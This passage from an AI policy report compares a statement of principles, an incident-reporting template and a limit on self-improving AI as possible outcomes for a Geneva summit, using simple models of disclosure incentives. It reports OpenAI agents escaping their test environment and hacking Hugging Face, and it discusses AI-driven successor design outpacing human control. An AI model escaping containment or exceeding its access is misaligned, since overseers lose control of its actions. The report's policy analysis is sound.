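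The G20 has a large advantage over the Paris signatories because the United States and China both belong to it. In *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), Krasodomski argues that Britain needs the support of both. That will be difficult. In September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But he signed the White House Accord that same month, so he seems to object less to controls than to other governments having a say in them. Companies can't join a G20 declaration, however, so a text that includes them would have to come from Geneva rather than Manchester.

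### The case for publishing nothing

Defenders of the Internet Governance Forum have argued for years that it is better off without a negotiated text, but it is hard to find a published version of that argument for a forum on frontier AI. The closest example is that the co-chairs of the UN scientific panel refused to recommend policies, though they still published a report.

One could make a decent case against adopting another declaration. Four texts have appeared since September, and a new one would mostly repeat them. Developers know about failed experiments and near misses that they won't discuss in front of a drafting committee, and American or Chinese officials may explore ideas more freely when there is no text to sign. A summit also gives ministers a deadline for their own announcements, whether or not it adopts a text.

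The argument works best for a closed session inside a summit. It works less well for the whole event, because companies and governments would lose a chance to make promises in public, and people outside the room, including nearly everyone the technology affects, would learn nothing.

### Three candidate texts

The comparison below applies the same five questions to three texts that Geneva could plausibly consider: a statement of principles, a common template for reporting AI incidents, and a limit on AI systems that improve themselves. The comparison is original to this report, and its answers are judgements.

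| | Statement of principles | Incident template | Limit on self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Nobody in particular | Developers, and an office that receives the reports | A handful of developers, plus the US and Chinese governments |
| Would they accept it? | Yes | The format, probably; the duty to report, less certainly | Some executives might if their rivals did; the two governments, not yet |
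| Would a breach show? | Almost never | Often, if the incident harmed an outsider | Rarely, without inspectors inside the company |
| Is another body better placed? | Several have already done it | Testing institutes could draft it, but a summit can recruit users | Yes, talks between the US and China |
| How soon would it date? | Slowly | The severity grades within a year or two, the rest later | Within months, if tied to measured capability |

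**Principles.** The best argument for principles is Burnham's, that his four points would let everyone talk "the same language". That has some value at the start of a negotiation. But no one can say what a company would have to do to violate "proportionate responsibility", and a principle that six rival companies can all celebrate probably doesn't require any of them to change. Principles also go out of date slowly because they require so little that is specific.

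A forum on frontier AI should publish a one-page template for incident reports. It would record which system was involved, whether the system was in training, internal use or public use, what it did, how serious the result was, how the developer noticed, and what the developer changed. Agreeing on the template is mostly a coordination problem, since everyone gains from comparable reports. The signatories in Paris recognised the value of aligning how they classify incidents but left open whether they needed a mechanism for cooperation, and those meeting in Geneva could finish that work.

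Getting companies to fill in the form is harder, because an honest report can bring bad publicity or a lawsuit. Suppose developers have 20 incidents in a year. In ten of them an AI system harms an outsider, who has an 80 per cent chance of making it public. The other ten affect only the developers themselves, and each has a 10 per cent chance of leaking. If the developers report nothing, the public will still hear of about nine incidents, eight of which harmed an outsider.

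In the earlier model of the race between two developers, a company keeps its word if the chance of exposure multiplied by the loss of reputation exceeds its gain from cheating, which is set at 1. Hiding an incident that harmed an outsider therefore leaves the company worse off if the loss exceeds 1.25. For an internal incident, where exposure is less likely, the loss has to exceed 10.

So the template would work fairly well for cases like the one in July, when OpenAI said its agents had escaped their test environment and hacked the software repository Hugging Face (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). It would work badly for the near misses that give the earliest warning. The whistleblower protection that the governments in Paris promised would help. If it raised the chance of a leak from 10 to 30 per cent, the loss would need to exceed only 3.3.

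Technical staff at the testing institutes would write a better form than ministers could, but a summit can bring in the companies and non-G7 governments. The form should carry a version number so that officials can revise the severity grades without renegotiating the rest.

**A limit on self-improvement.** This is the text with the most at stake. In a letter Burnham read to MPs, the AI Security Institute wrote that companies already use AI to build their next models, and that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though it stressed how uncertain this was.

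Executives are more open to a limit than they were. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all called in September for slower development, and in a November essay Amodei backed measures to manage its pace, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. But an executive can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone, and Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its own promise to pause.

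Governments are further from agreement on the pace of development. Robert Trager, the memo's senior author, sees little hope for now that the United States and China will accept a binding treaty on it. In an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, translated into Greek as *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Trager, 2026), he proposes a dedicated international body for AI standards, modelled on those that oversee global finance. Even the leaders who signed the Call for Control did not ask for a slowdown.

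The wording is also a problem. Suppose the text required a person to approve every decision an AI system makes in designing its successor. If the system makes 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, the person has 29 seconds for each. The company would comply without anyone being in control. A numerical threshold is easier to apply but would soon be out of date. If governments set it at tasks ten times as long as today's systems can handle, developers would reach it in 13 to 23 months at the panel's estimated rate. That might be just after the next summit, or two summits later.

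Checking compliance would require people inside the companies. Burnham suggested that independent experts could work within the laboratories. Byrne's complaint about redactions shows that evaluators need the right to publish their conclusions as well as access.

Given these answers, the incident template is the best candidate for Geneva. Each company that agrees to use it could enter the date of its first report in a public register. Companies could also state on the form how much of the work on a new model was done by AI systems without human review. Reporting this would not impose a limit, but anyone who later tries to write one will need the information.

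### Where other readers would decide differently

The ranking depends heavily on how dangerous self-improving AI is and how soon it might arrive. Suppose a template has a 60 per cent chance of adoption and would prevent 5 units of harm, while a limit has a 5 per cent chance of adoption. The template is then worth 3 units on average, and the limit is worth more if it would prevent over 60 units. Someone who expects a serious risk of losing control within a few years will think the limit would prevent far more than that, and should press for it despite the poor odds. Geneva could attempt both, unless attempting the limit would drive away a government or company that would have accepted the template.

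A reader who cares most about keeping the United States and China in one process might choose the principles. Both countries signed the New Delhi text, which committed them to little, and even a weak shared sentence can be useful to campaigners years later. A reader who thinks governments use voluntary schemes to delay legislation would distrust the template and want a date by which reporting becomes compulsory.

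People also disagree about what counts as an incident. Many participants in the Global Network Initiative's workshop wanted summits to deal with current harms, such as biometric surveillance and the use of communities' data without consent. A template designed for escaped agents would leave out nearly all of these. Including them would make the template more useful to most of the world's governments, but it would also cover far more companies and agencies, some with much stronger reasons not to report.
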